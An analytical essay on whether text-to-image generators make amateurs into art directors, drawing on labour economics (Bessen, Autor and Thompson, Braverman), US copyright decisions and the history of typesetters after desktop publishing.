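# Do Image Generators Turn Amateurs into Art Directors? The Argument and the Desktop Publishing Precedent

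## The claim that image generators make everyone an art director

A text-to-image generator is software that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion introduced the technique to a wide public in 2022, and chatbots now offer it as an ordinary feature. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that by November 2026 people were making 4 billion images a week with its tools alone. Many of these pictures look finished, and making one requires no training in drawing or typography.

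An art director decides what an image or layout should do, instructs the people who make it, and selects and corrects the result. Someone who types a prompt and picks one picture out of several does something similar, hence the half-joking claim that everyone is an art director now. Trained professionals disagree about what this means for them. Some expect a flood of poor amateur images to increase demand for their work. They point to desktop publishing, the composing of pages on a personal computer, which spread from 1985 and which, they say, made more work for graphic designers. Others expect the price of skilled work to fall once anyone can get a passable version for almost nothing.

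### How the generators work and what they can do

In *Why the design industry should embrace text-to-image creative revolution*, Wilkinson (2023) outlined for fellow designers how image generators work. Engineers train one neural network (a program that adjusts itself to examples) on millions of images and link it to another that handles language, and the combined system learns which pictures go with which words.

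Stable Diffusion and many of its rivals use a method called diffusion. In training, engineers add random speckle to captioned pictures and adjust the program until it can estimate and remove the speckle. To make a picture, the program starts from pure speckle and cleans it up in steps, while the prompt steers each step towards pictures with similar captions. A different starting speckle gives a different picture from the same prompt, so users curate by generating several versions and choosing among them. The program tends to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open with what was common in its training pictures. Wilkinson's colleagues could often tell from the look alone which generator had made an image, though the differences had narrowed by 2023.

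Lettering used to give away AI-generated images. Walters (2025) interviewed dozens of designers and image-makers for *Ultra process*, published in the design journal *Eye*. One of them, Dines of Studio Blup, could not get Midjourney to draw a diamond-covered letter E for an Elton John pitch, and the client preferred a version that the studio built in a 3D program. By September 2026, fixing lettering had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* tells users to put the exact wording in quotation marks, describe its position and typography, spell unusual names letter by letter, and check the result. With Google's *Nano Banana 2*, a rival generator, users can also translate the words inside an image.

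Editing has improved in the same way. Users can pin a comment to part of a picture, or ask for a new background or a new line of copy, and the rest is more likely than before to stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). To keep a character consistent across a series, a user generates one reference picture and includes it with each new scene. The software now does some of the composing too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, Images 2.0, an earlier 2026 release, gathers material on the subject, plans the composition and works out how the elements should relate to one another before it draws anything.

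OpenAI sells these products, so its warnings deserve more weight than its praise. It concedes that repeated edits can still alter details the user meant to keep, and that when part of a picture must stay identical to the pixel, the user has to paste the approved edit into the original. Developers can increase the amount of planning the November 2026 models do for dense text and complicated layouts, but OpenAI warns in its *Image generation* documentation that this can slow the work and introduce unwanted changes.

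### A poster for a small theatre

Suppose a ninety-seat theatre needs a poster for a two-week run of *The Cherry Orchard*, Chekhov's play about a family that loses its estate. Somebody sets the brief, which covers the target audience, dates, prices, sponsors' logos and budget. Chekhov called the play a comedy and this production is staged as one, so the art director rules out mournful blossom and asks for a joke, an axe in an umbrella stand. An illustrator draws it three ways, and the art director picks one and asks for a smaller axe. A graphic designer lays out the title, dates and box-office number so that passers-by can read them from across the road, then adapts the design for the programme cover and phone screens. Finally, someone prepares the files for print, with enough resolution, a margin for trimming, and colours converted from the screen's red, green and blue to the printer's inks.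 In a theatre this size, one freelancer may do everything after the brief.

A prompt replaces the drawing almost entirely. The theatre's manager can have a dozen pictures of an axe in an umbrella stand within a few minutes. A prompt also replaces much of the layout, at least for a single poster, because the title and dates can come out correctly spelled as part of the picture. But because the text is part of the picture, moving the Thursday performance to half past seven takes another edit and another careful look at everything else. In a designer's file, the same change would take a few keystrokes.

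Print preparation is a closer call. The September models can produce at most 8,294,400 pixels per image, and OpenAI labels anything above 3,686,400 experimental. On an A2 poster (420 by 594 millimetres), the upper limit gives about 146 pixels per inch. Printers commonly ask for 300, which would take roughly four times as many pixels. The shortfall need not ruin the job, because people read a poster from a distance and enlarging software can add pixels, but the manager has to know about it. Digital Synopsis' *10 Things Every Graphic Designer Wants To Say Out Loud* (2026) includes the joke "Everyone is a graphic designer till the printer asks for a vector file." A vector file stores shapes as geometry, so it prints sharply at any size. The joke was already a little out of date when it appeared on 30 November 2026, since OpenAI offers developers vector output from its GPT-Image-2.6 models.

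A poster made with an image generator still needs a brief. ChatGPT's poster template has places for the information to convey and the style, like a short briefing form, but someone has to find out that the theatre's regulars are retired and that the manager wants to attract students.

Art direction is the exception, because the prompt leaves that job to whoever is typing. If the manager types only "a poster for *The Cherry Orchard*", the program will still choose the mood, style and composition, quite possibly using cherry blossom. The poster may look professional, but nobody will have decided to present the play as a comedy.

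### The argument in four premises

The hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. Image generators let untrained people make finished-looking images cheaply.
2. Most of these people lack the judgement to direct, choose and correct, so much of what they make is poor.
3. Buyers notice, and will pay for trained judgement.
4. Demand for that judgement grows enough to leave professionals better off than before.

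Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but a particular picture can be harder to get than just any picture. Marc Català, of the design studio Mucho, told Walters that generators save no time when a designer has something specific in mind, and that hours of prompting had sometimes got him nowhere. The photographer Rankin found the images easy to make but costly to retouch. Both were talking about software older than the 2026 releases, which mainly improved this kind of control, so getting a particular picture has probably become easier.

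The usual evidence for the second premise is that experienced designers get more out of the tools than beginners do. Català's colleague Pablo Juncadella said that the tools are "better suited to those with the most experience and expertise", because a person who understands lighting, composition and the history of photography will explore better. Digital Synopsis makes a similar point in a slogan: "AI made everyone a designer. It didn't make everyone good." OpenAI's sample prompts lend this some support. The one for a bakery logo includes "a strong silhouette, and balanced negative space", which few bakers would think to ask for.

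Yet the same samples are also a reason for doubt, because anybody can copy them. Users of Images 2.5 can share the prompt with the picture, so the next person only has to swap in new details. Software that plans the composition also supplies some of the judgement. The second premise was stronger in 2023 than it is now, and experiments are needed to find out how far it still holds.

Defenders of the third premise seldom address the fact that the untrained maker and the buyer are often the same person. A theatre manager who cannot see that the blossom poster is weak while making it may well not see it a week later, when deciding whether to hire someone. Recognising a good poster is easier than producing one, though, and the manager may learn from empty seats or from the better poster of the theatre down the road. The premise requires buyers to notice weak work in some such way, which is more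 plausible for a national brand that tests its advertising than for a ninety-seat theatre. Darrel Rees, who runs an illustration agency, told Walters that most clients value originality and that some already ask for a guarantee that no AI has gone into a commission. Rees also expected clients who now use stock pictures to find generated ones an appealing cheap alternative. That would split the market, and the premise would hold in only one part of it.

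Adobe Design's *When AI-generated output is effortless, experience is your edge* describes trained judgement as the ability to "diagnose, defend, and decide", which means finding out what is wrong, justifying a solution to the client, and choosing. A freelancer who has always charged for a poster may struggle to charge separately for a diagnosis.

Design Work Life's *Will AI Take Over Graphic Design?* states the fourth premise plainly. It argues that cheaper basic design enlarges the market by letting more businesses invest in visual communication, and that companies that can make simple graphics in-house become more likely to spend on branding and strategy. The second claim is a guess about budgets, since a company that saves money on flyers may keep it instead of spending it on branding.

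Desktop publishing appears to show the whole sequence happening once before. Adobe Design's *Creativity is human* says it did not reduce the number of designers but "created greater demand", and the other Adobe essay tells designers that they have been "exactly here" before. Adobe sells design software to professionals and puts generators in it, so it has an interest in their optimism. Its account of desktop publishing may still be right, but it needs checking against employment records rather than the memories of people who lived through the change.

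### The worry about deskilling

Deskilling is a change in work that lets less trained people do it, and so lowers the value of the training. Those who argue that image generators deskill design can accept the first two premises in full, because their argument only requires amateur work to be acceptable, not good. Say the theatre used to pay a freelancer £300 for a poster. The manager now makes a worse one for nothing, the audience comes anyway, and the theatre spends the £300 on lighting. Many beginners earn their first money from small commissions like this, so losing them would also cut off the supply of experienced designers on whom the hopeful argument relies. When John Pobojewski, a partner at the Chicago studio Span, spoke on a panel about AI to an audience made up mostly of junior designers, he found the mood "politely and professionally terrified".

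The main threat to illustrators may come from professional art directors rather than amateurs. Pum Lefebure, of the studio Design Army, told Walters that five years earlier a project would have needed an animator and a 3D modeller; now she can type an idea at two in the morning and see it at once. Design Army still has such specialists, but the example suggests that generators may let art directors do their own illustration, which would help them but hurt illustrators. Dylan Kendle, a graphic designer who enjoys the tools, sees machine learning removing billable hours from suppliers further down the chain.

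The precedent can also support the worry. Lefebure does not want to be the designer who still works with typesetters, the workers who turned a manuscript and a designer's instructions into composed type, because even the best of them is "no longer relevant". She meant this as a reason to adopt generators, but it is equally a reminder that desktop publishing had losers. The hopeful argument works only if today's designers are in the position of the designers of 1985, not the typesetters. Eric Heiman, of the studio Volume, doubts that the comparison holds at all. He said the Macintosh changed how designers produced their work, whereas the new tools may "eliminate the producer altogether". The theatre poster partly supports him. Desktop publishing took over typesetting and left the drawing to people, but a generator does the drawing, much of the layout and, unless someone intervenes, the art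 direction.

The journalist Brian Merchant, responding to a claim by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that AI would democratise creativity, wrote that it would let corporations "squeeze creative labour" and use artists' existing work without asking them. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI does list publicly available information on the internet among its sources. Merchant's objection is about fairness, and it could be right even if the number of design jobs rose.

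The worry's weak point is that it tends to assume a fixed amount of design work. If cheap pictures lead theatres, cafés and software firms to want many more of them, a smaller share of the work could still amount to more work. The fourth premise doesn't guarantee this outcome, but the worry gives no reason to rule it out.

### Whether prompting counts as directing

Sebastian Koseda, a designer who works with AI companies, suggested to Walters that designers may always have been prompt engineers and that the process has only become faster. American copyright law offers an outside test of that idea, because those who apply it have had to consider what a person contributes by typing instructions.

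In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to be the authors of the resulting pictures. Prompts work largely as instructions that convey ideas, which copyright does not protect. In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times does not change this, since each attempt is another roll of the dice. The Office found the comparison with hiring an artist imperfect because a client can oversee, direct and understand the artist's contribution, while a prompter lacks that control over the software.

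So by the Office's account, someone who only prompts falls short of an art director as well as an author. That seems too harsh a description of the work. Art directors do not usually become the authors of the illustrations they commission, because copyright depends on who made the expression, whereas a client cares whether the choices were good. The comparison with a commissioned artist is more relevant, because directing depends on the maker following the direction. The tools have changed in this respect since the report. The Office also said that people who do more than prompt can claim copyright in their own creative arrangement or alteration of generated material, and in any drawing of their own that remains visible in the output. That seems to cover some uses of the sketching feature in Images 2.5. Work made with tools that let a user select and redo parts of a picture might also qualify,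 case by case.

The courts have settled less than the Copyright Office has. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, upheld the refusal to register a picture for which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author. The judges held that the Copyright Act requires a human author but did not decide how much prompting would make a person one. Jason Allen brought that question to a federal court in Colorado in 2024, over a Midjourney image that he says took at least 624 prompts. In the United States, on the Office's view, another company could copy the theatre's generated axe and umbrella stand, and the manager would have no copyright in the picture to stop it.

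The dispute over the profession depends on four things that researchers can measure: the quality of what untrained people make with generators, the number of professional jobs, what those jobs pay, and how much skill they require. These may not change together. The number of jobs could grow while pay falls, if the tools let less trained people into the occupation. Average pay could hold steady while the typical designer earns less and a few sought-after art directors earn much more.

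## What economic theory predicts for professional designers

Whether designers gain work when pictures become cheaper depends largely on how many more pictures people then buy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen studied the same question for cloth, steel and cars, industries in which machines kept reducing the labour needed for each unit. Employment in all three grew for decades before it shrank, and Bessen explained both trends with one short model.

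### When faster work makes more work

Suppose the freelancer who designs the ninety-seat theatre's poster spends ten hours on it and earns £30 an hour, so the poster costs £300. Write w for the wage and A for output per hour, here a tenth of a poster. If freelancers compete, the price p settles at the cost of the labour:

p = w/A

Customers buy a quantity D(p) that depends on the price. The hours of work they create, L, equal that quantity divided by output per hour:

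L = D(p)/A

When A rises, each poster takes fewer hours, which lowers L, but each poster also costs less, which raises D(p). The balance depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If e is the same at every price, D(p) is proportional to p^(−e). Putting w/A in place of p, and holding the wage constant, gives

L ∝ A^(e−1)

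If a generator does the drawing, which used to take five of the ten hours, A doubles and the price halves to £150. If e is 2, customers who used to buy 100 posters buy 400, and the total work doubles from 1,000 hours to 2,000. If e is 0.5, they buy only 141 posters, and the work falls by 29 per cent, to 707 hours. If e is exactly 1, they buy 200 posters and the work stays at 1,000 hours. The fourth premise of the hopeful argument, that demand grows enough to leave professionals better off, therefore requires e to be above 1.

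Elasticity can change over time, however. Bessen borrowed an idea from Jules Dupuit, a French engineer writing in 1844, that people have many uses for a product and value them differently. Somebody buys a first set of clothes even when cloth is expensive, but buys curtains only when it is cheap. While most uses are still too expensive, a lower price adds many new ones. Once people have curtains, it adds hardly any. Bessen's rough estimates put the elasticity for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, and for cars at 6.77 in 1910 and 0.15 in 2007. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. By 2011, the mills weaving cotton and man-made fabrics employed 16,000 production workers, down from more than 300,000 in 1958, though imports caused some of that loss.

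The same thing could happen with pictures. Suppose that the uses people have for a commissioned picture are worth £100 on average, with many minor uses and a few valuable ones (an exponential distribution, one of the shapes Bessen analysed). Then e equals the price divided by £100. At £300 it is 3, so cheaper pictures mean much more work. When the price reaches £100, professional hours are about two and a half times what they were at £300. At £10 they are about three-fifths of what they were at £300. On these made-up figures, designers' work would grow and then shrink to less than they started with, and a study made during the growth would seem to support the optimists.

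Bessen expects demand to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs among people with varied uses for it. Design partly fits this description. Many cafés and small theatres have never commissioned an illustration, and might at £50. But stock photographs already offered decent pictures cheaply before 2022, and a theatre that stages one production every two months can use only so many pictures on its walls and in its emails.

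Bessen's model also holds the wage constant to isolate the effect on jobs, so even a doubling of hours would not show that designers earn more per hour.

### Tasks, occupations and complete automation

All this assumes that people still do some of the work. If software makes the whole poster, making four times as many still takes no human hours. An earlier paper, *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016), separates tasks from occupations for this reason. A task is one step in the work, such as drawing an umbrella stand. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers hire one kind of worker to perform. Automation is complete when machines take over the entire bundle and partial when they take over or speed up only some of it.

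Complete automation of an occupation has been rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others, such as boarding-house keeper, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. Partial automation can be extensive without destroying jobs. Nineteenth-century machinery removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, and the number of weavers rose.

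The tasks left to the freelancer limit how far the price of the poster can fall. Suppose the ten hours consist of two for the brief and the idea, five for drawing, two for layout and one for print files. If software does the drawing, five hours remain. If it also does the layout, three remain and the price falls to £90, which further improvements in drawing or layout software can't lower. Each extra poster that customers order then brings three hours of paid work.

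The software that automates part of the freelancer's job automates all the work of an illustrator hired only to draw the axe and umbrella stand. Many illustrators also interpret a text and propose ideas, so the occupation as a whole might survive in a reduced form. Still, Bessen's historical record is less reassuring than it was. He expected partial automation to continue for ten or twenty years because the AI of the time failed badly at many tasks that people perform, and AI can now do a good number of them. He also warned that later AI might replace many more occupations entirely, in which case demand would no longer protect them.

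Partial automation can also cost jobs by helping one occupation take over another's work. Bessen's example is the movement of page composition from typesetters to graphic designers. In his model, when one group of workers becomes more productive, a neighbouring group loses jobs if employers substitute the first group's work for the second's more readily than customers respond to lower prices. Pum Lefebure's late-night experiments suggest how this could happen in an agency. If an art director with a generator can do most of an illustrator's routine work, cheaper campaigns would have to bring in a great deal of new business before illustrators regained any of the work they had lost.

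### When customers do the work themselves

Airline check-in kiosks are an example of what Bessen calls self-service. The traveller presses the keys that an agent used to press, so the agent may lose work even if the total amount of work does not shrink. Bessen does not count this as automation, and sees no particular reason for it to cause unemployment across the economy, since it may even increase the total labour involved.

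An image generator combines automation with self-service. It automates the drawing of the umbrella stand, and it lets the theatre's manager, instead of a freelancer, decide what the poster should show, pick a version and ask for a smaller axe. The phrase "everyone is an art director" refers almost entirely to the self-service. Self-service weakens the usual defence of partial automation, which is that professionals would keep the work of briefing, choosing and correcting.

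Bessen's formula has no term for self-service, but one is easy to add. If customers make a share s of the pictures in demand for themselves, and professionals' output per hour doubles, professional hours become 2^(e−1) × (1 − s) times their old level. At e = 2 this is 2(1 − s), so professionals' hours increase only if s is below one half. The table gives results for other values, with the old level of hours set at 100.

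| Elasticity e | No self-service | s = 25% | s = 50% | s = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 53 | 35 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 106 | 71 | 35 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 50 |

So professionals can lose work even in a booming market. However, only pictures that customers would otherwise have bought count towards s, so s can't be inferred from the total number of generated images. Most of those images presumably take no work from anyone, because nobody would have paid a designer for them at any likely price.

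The theatre also pays for the manager's time. At £20 an hour, three hours of prompting and checking costs £60, not much less than a £90 poster from a freelancer using the same software. Professionals who pass on their savings from the software can therefore keep some customers. Their position worsens when the software gets easier for beginners, because self-service then takes the manager less time and becomes cheaper, while the freelancer works no faster.

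Testing the claim that bad amateur pictures create work for professionals requires one more term. Let r be the professional time that an amateur picture eventually leads to, through repairs, replacements or commissions from a disappointed client, as a fraction of the time an ordinary job takes. At e = 2, hours become 2(1 − s + rs) times the old level. If customers make 80 per cent of the pictures themselves, professionals work as many hours as before only when r reaches 0.375, or three commissions' worth of work for every eight amateur pictures. At 60 per cent, one commission for every six is enough. Nobody arguing that poor amateur work will rescue the profession seems to have estimated r, which matters at least as much as how poor the work is.

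### Pay depends on which tasks go

In *Expertise* (2025), the MIT economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation can raise or lower an occupation's wages, depending on whether it takes over the simple tasks or the expert ones. They assume that workers can do every task up to their level of expertise and none above it, and that anyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. If machines take over the simple tasks, the remaining ones are harder on average. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises while employment falls relative to other occupations. If machines take over the expert tasks, people with less training can enter, so employment rises and pay falls.

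For example, computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the more specialised work of pricing and checking stock against specifications, and were left with counting, weighing and shelving. Between 1980 and 2018, employment of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Employment of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

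To see whether the pattern held more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They scored each task by how rare and specialised its vocabulary was, assuming that a word like "conduit" appears only when the job requires knowing about conduits. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by a little under 2 per cent and its employment fell by about 5 per cent, relative to other occupations. Separately, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain jobs. Proofreaders, who are close to the design trades, moved up the expertise scale because they lost simple tasks such as laying the proof beside the copy on a reading board.

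MIT Sloan quotes Thompson on the opposite example of taxi drivers, who once relied on a deep knowledge of local streets that satellite navigation has made unnecessary. In remarks to *The Atlantic* that MIT News reproduces, Autor summarizes the test as whether technology "enhances a worker's expertise or commodifies that expertise".

An illustrator looks most like the taxi driver. Drawing takes the longest to learn, and a generator removes the need for it. Many people can do the tasks that remain, such as reading the brief, agreeing a deadline and sending files, so the theory predicts lower pay and more people offering illustration, including some who cannot draw. It predicts less harm to an illustrator whom editors hire for ideas. If the hard part is thinking of an axe in an umbrella stand, drawing is closer to a supporting task.

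Image generators could affect layout designers in either way. Cutting out backgrounds and resizing a poster for phone screens are chores, and a designer who no longer does them spends more of the day on difficult work. Deciding what a passer-by should read first and arranging the type accordingly takes training. Generators used to leave that decision to the designer, but as they get better at planning compositions, the layout designer's situation becomes more like the inventory clerk's.

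Art directors do best because they seldom did the drawing themselves. Generators mainly spare them waiting and coordinating suppliers, and leave them to decide what an image is for and whether it works. New tasks may also arise, such as checking generated work for errors or keeping a campaign's images consistent. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), workers in new kinds of work earn a premium because the expertise it requires is scarce. Art directors would benefit from that premium if the new tasks are harder than writing a prompt.

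These predictions are tentative. Autor and Thompson's word scores rate managers oddly low because managers' job descriptions use vague everyday phrases like "improve efficiency", and an art director's score would probably be too low for the same reason. Their model also assumes that the elasticity of demand for every occupation is above 1, but the elasticity for design is unknown. They acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks, that customers may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted, so faster clerks put others out of work. Telephone operators lost jobs far faster than the theory would suggest, which Autor and Thompson attribute partly to automation that left too few tasks behind. The same could happen to illustrators who live on routine commissions.

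Self-service is a bigger problem for the theory, which requires workers in an occupation to keep the tasks that machines don't take over. With a kiosk or an image generator, the customer does those tasks instead. An art director's expertise may become scarcer among professionals, but a theatre manager who is content to do without it won't pay for it.

Average pay can also hide a widening gap between designers. Bessen suggests why pay within an occupation might become more unequal when a new tool takes a long time to learn. Suppose one designer produces and earns 20 per cent more than another, and new software doubles a designer's output but takes months to master. The faster designer earns enough extra to justify learning it, but the slower one does not and carries on as before, so the gap between them grows from 20 per cent to 140 per cent. Typing prompts takes minutes to learn, which should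 keep this effect small. It would be larger if good results depended on years of training in composition.

### Braverman and the control of work

Bessen, Autor and Thompson treat the division of work into tasks as given. Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers change it deliberately. Following Karl Marx, he reasoned that an employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work, and so has to control how the worker uses it. The surest way to do this, he thought, is to separate conception from execution, with managers planning the work and everyone else carrying out steps so simple that any worker could replace any other. This is the best-known form of the deskilling thesis.

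Employers have a financial motive to divide jobs, which the mathematician Charles Babbage described in 1832. If one person does a whole job, the employer pays a skilled rate even for the easy parts. An employer who divides the job pays only for the skill each part needs. In the theatre's case, ten hours at £30 an hour cost £300. If only two of those hours need a trained designer and a £12-an-hour assistant can do the other eight, the poster costs £156.

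Applied to image generators, Braverman's thesis predicts that a company will have a few senior people write the house style into templates and prompts, and pay junior staff much less to fill in the blanks. The thesis fits the theatre manager less well, since they have nobody above them and decide what the picture should show while the software executes it. If "everyone is an art director" were true, more people would be deciding what pictures should show, the opposite of what Braverman foresaw. But many people who use generators at work are employees following someone else's brief, and a template that sets the style, colours and layout leaves them little to decide.

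Critics have long objected that Braverman treated one tendency as a general law. *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), by the sociologist Paul Attewell, collects theoretical, empirical and methodological criticisms of the claim that capitalism keeps making work less skilled. Studies of whole workforces mostly found a modest rise in skill, or little change, as new occupations replaced old ones. Other critics argued that Braverman ignored workers' ability to resist and managers' need for their cooperation.

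Braverman's defenders reply that he never proposed a law without exceptions. Carter, in *Defending Marx and Braverman*, points out that Braverman himself wrote that management achieved this control "only within definite limits and unevenly among industries", and argues that a tendency can be real without prevailing everywhere. That is a fair reading, and it also answers part of the evidence, because average skill can rise across a country while a particular craft is ruined. But it makes the thesis less predictive. *Revisiting the issue of class structure in Labor and Monopoly Capital*, which also finds counter-tendencies in Braverman's book, concludes that the overall outcome is more indeterminate than he suggested. For designers, the thesis is more useful for identifying what to watch, namely who decides what a picture should be once the software has arrived, than for forecasting how many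 designers there will be.

### What would settle it

The most important missing quantity is how many more pictures people commission when professionals lower their prices, followed by how many would-be clients make their own pictures and how often those clients return to professionals for help. Sales records from online marketplaces can help estimate these quantities, but they cover only customers who still use the marketplaces.

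Other evidence has to combine employment and pay, because either figure alone fits several theories. If the number of designers rises while their pay falls, image generators have probably removed expert tasks from the job and let less trained people into the field. If both fall, the more likely cause is clients doing their own design work or near-complete automation. A rise in both would support the hopeful argument, but only if the typical designer benefited and not just a few art directors.

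Fewer jobs combined with higher pay is the hardest result to interpret. It could mean that generators have taken over routine tasks and made trained judgement scarcer, or that demand for design is saturated, as demand for cloth eventually was. Average pay would also rise if studios stopped hiring beginners, because the figures would include fewer low earners, even if no one got a raise. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same designers over several years and count how many newcomers find a first job.

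## What happened to typesetters and graphic designers after 1985

Desktop publishing ended typesetting as a separate trade, while the number of graphic designers grew. Optimists take this as proof that cheap tools bring professionals more customers, but the number could also have grown because designers took over the typesetters' work. Knowing who did what before the Macintosh helps in judging between these explanations.

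### Making a page before and after the Macintosh

Suppose the ninety-seat theatre printed an eight-page programme in 1984. The designer received a typed manuscript, drew a layout, and specified the typeface, type size and column width. A typesetter then retyped every word on a phototypesetter, a machine that exposed letters onto photographic paper. Someone cut up the strips of text and stuck them to a board, a job known as paste-up. At the printer's, workers called strippers combined film negatives of the text and photographs into whole pages, which the firm used to make printing plates.

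If the director's note ran four lines too long, the designer marked the change on a proof and sent it back. The typesetter reset the passage, and somebody pasted up the page again. Brown (2022), in *Out of Sorts*, a dissertation on the history of typographic labour, points out that designers in the 1970s never saw a design in full until it came off the press. They could only approximate the type and leave the details to the typesetting shop. Typesetters decided on spacing and hyphenation, following strict conventions, and most had also trained as proofreaders.

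Four products brought most of these steps onto one desk. Apple's Macintosh, launched in 1984, displayed a page on screen much as it would print. PostScript, a language from Adobe, described letters and lines as shapes, so the same file could go to an office printer for checking and to a professional machine for the final copy. Apple's LaserWriter, an office printer that used PostScript, went on sale in 1985, as did Aldus's PageMaker, a program that let users run text into columns and drag pictures into place. By 1987, the theatre's designer could load the director's note from a disk, see that it ran over, and shrink the type by half a point to make it fit.

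### Why designers took over the composing

It isn't obvious why designers ended up using the new software. Typesetters knew more about type, and Babbage's reasoning about dividing jobs suggests that a studio should have bought the Macintosh for a lower-paid assistant to use.

Bessen, who wrote early desktop publishing software before becoming an economist, argues that designers began composing pages themselves because it made revisions faster. Under the old system, every change had to go to the typesetter and back. With desktop publishing, designers could see each change on screen immediately. Suppose a designer needed five minutes to mark up and explain a correction, and the typesetting shop returned the new version the next morning. If the designer could make the same change on screen in two minutes, sending it out would take three more minutes of the designer's time and a night's wait,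 even if the typesetter charged nothing.

Brown writes that the typesetting industry depended on the gap between writing a text and printing it, because somebody had to retype what the author had typed. That work disappeared when writers began to deliver their text on tape or disk. Designers took over the composing and left many of the small decisions about spacing to the software's default settings. According to CreativePro's typography column *dot-font*, designers either learned to set type or hoped that the program's defaults would "magically do the job for them".

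The same reasoning applies to image generators, but it is less reassuring for designers. When revisions take little effort, work moves towards the person who knows what change they want. In 1985 that person was the designer, and the typesetter followed instructions. Now it may be an art director, but it may equally be the theatre's manager, who no longer has to spend time explaining changes to a freelancer.

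A rise in the number of designers is also weak evidence that cheaper pages increased demand, because designers took over work from typesetters. Suppose the 1984 programme took twelve hours of design and eighteen hours of typesetting and paste-up, and by 1987 the designer could do the typesetting and paste-up on screen in six hours. The designer's work would have risen by 50 per cent, from twelve hours to eighteen, even though the theatre ordered no more programmes and the total work fell from thirty hours to eighteen. Image generators give designers less work to take over from illustrators, because drawing the axe now takes minutes.

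### The losses before 1985

Typesetters had already been through one mechanisation. The Linotype, which cast a whole line of type from molten metal, had its first successful test in 1886 and soon spread through newspaper plants. In a talk transcribed on rud.is, Brown recounts how younger typesetters rushed to learn the machine while thousands of older or more narrowly trained workers were displaced. The International Typographical Union, founded in 1852 to represent hand compositors, responded by seeking control of the machines, and in 1892 it won a contract giving it jurisdiction over those at the *New York Tribune*. Over the following decades, newspapers and magazines grew enough to make up for the lost jobs.

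Demand for print did not save typesetters' jobs a second time. Photographic and computer typesetting eliminated more jobs than they created, mostly before the Macintosh existed. Employers had been looking for ways to bypass the Linotype and the union since at least the 1940s. In the late 1940s, the American Newspaper Publishers Association set aside $280,000 for research into photographic and electronic typesetting. When the union's Chicago members went on strike in 1947, the *Chicago Tribune* kept publishing by having its clerical staff set the paper on special typewriters, though the columns looked uneven.

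By the 1970s, typesetting equipment had reached ordinary offices. Brown reproduces a 1977 advertisement for a small phototypesetter called the AlphaComp. It shows a frowning man in a lab coat beside a young secretary and promises that she can match him "word for word" after a couple of hours' instruction. Advertisers exaggerate, and typing was the easy part of his job, but people now make much the same pitch for image generators. *The New York Times* set its last pages on Linotypes in July 1978. A compositor with 26 years in the trade told a film-maker that his knowledge was "all locked up in a little box now called a computer".

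The sociologists Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, analysed figures for the American printing industry from 1931 to 1978. They found that printers' skill levels had fallen, largely because firms had switched to more mechanised techniques, especially computerised typesetting. They traced the switch to shrinking profit margins after the Second World War, which pushed large printers to look for savings. A 1987 follow-up study of newspapers, by Kalleberg, Wallace and three colleagues, found that composing-room staff had fallen drastically and that many of those who remained did only paste-up. These findings support Braverman's deskilling thesis better than most economy-wide evidence does. But the first study stops seven years before PageMaker, so the findings can't show what desktop publishing did.

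According to Brown, the heaviest losses from the 1980s onwards probably fell on non-union phototypesetting shops, whose staff were more often women and people of colour than the union's members were. Hochwald, in an anthropological dissertation on New York newspapers, traces this workforce to the arrival of computerised typesetting in the mid-1970s, when jobs that had belonged to skilled men turned partly into clerical "women's work" and partly into technical and professional jobs for both sexes. So the typical typesetter who lost work to a designer with a Macintosh was probably not one of the well-paid craftsmen of the Linotype era, many of whom had already left, some on good terms.

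### What the printers' unions won and lost

The union had won these good terms. For years its contracts kept out machines that could run a Linotype from punched tape, so union members had to retype news agency stories that had arrived ready to print. The union called this "reproduction", and others called it "bogus". The New York branch gave way in 1964 and let newspapers use tape from outside, but only if employers paid all the profits from the new machinery into a fund for workers displaced by automation. Many firms found this too expensive. Similar agreements on phototypesetting and computers followed, and during the 1970s the union gradually gave up control of the work in return for secure jobs and pensions for its existing members.

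This was a good bargain for existing union members, but it did nothing for those who came after them. In the talk, Brown says that the union, confident in its existing arrangements, decided not to organise the new phototypesetting shops, which hired women at a fraction of the union wage. Employers could therefore move work to cheaper shops without breaking a contract. The International Typographical Union, then the oldest continuously running union in the United States, dissolved in 1986, and its few remaining branches joined larger unions. PageMaker had been on sale for only about a year, far too short a time to have caused this.

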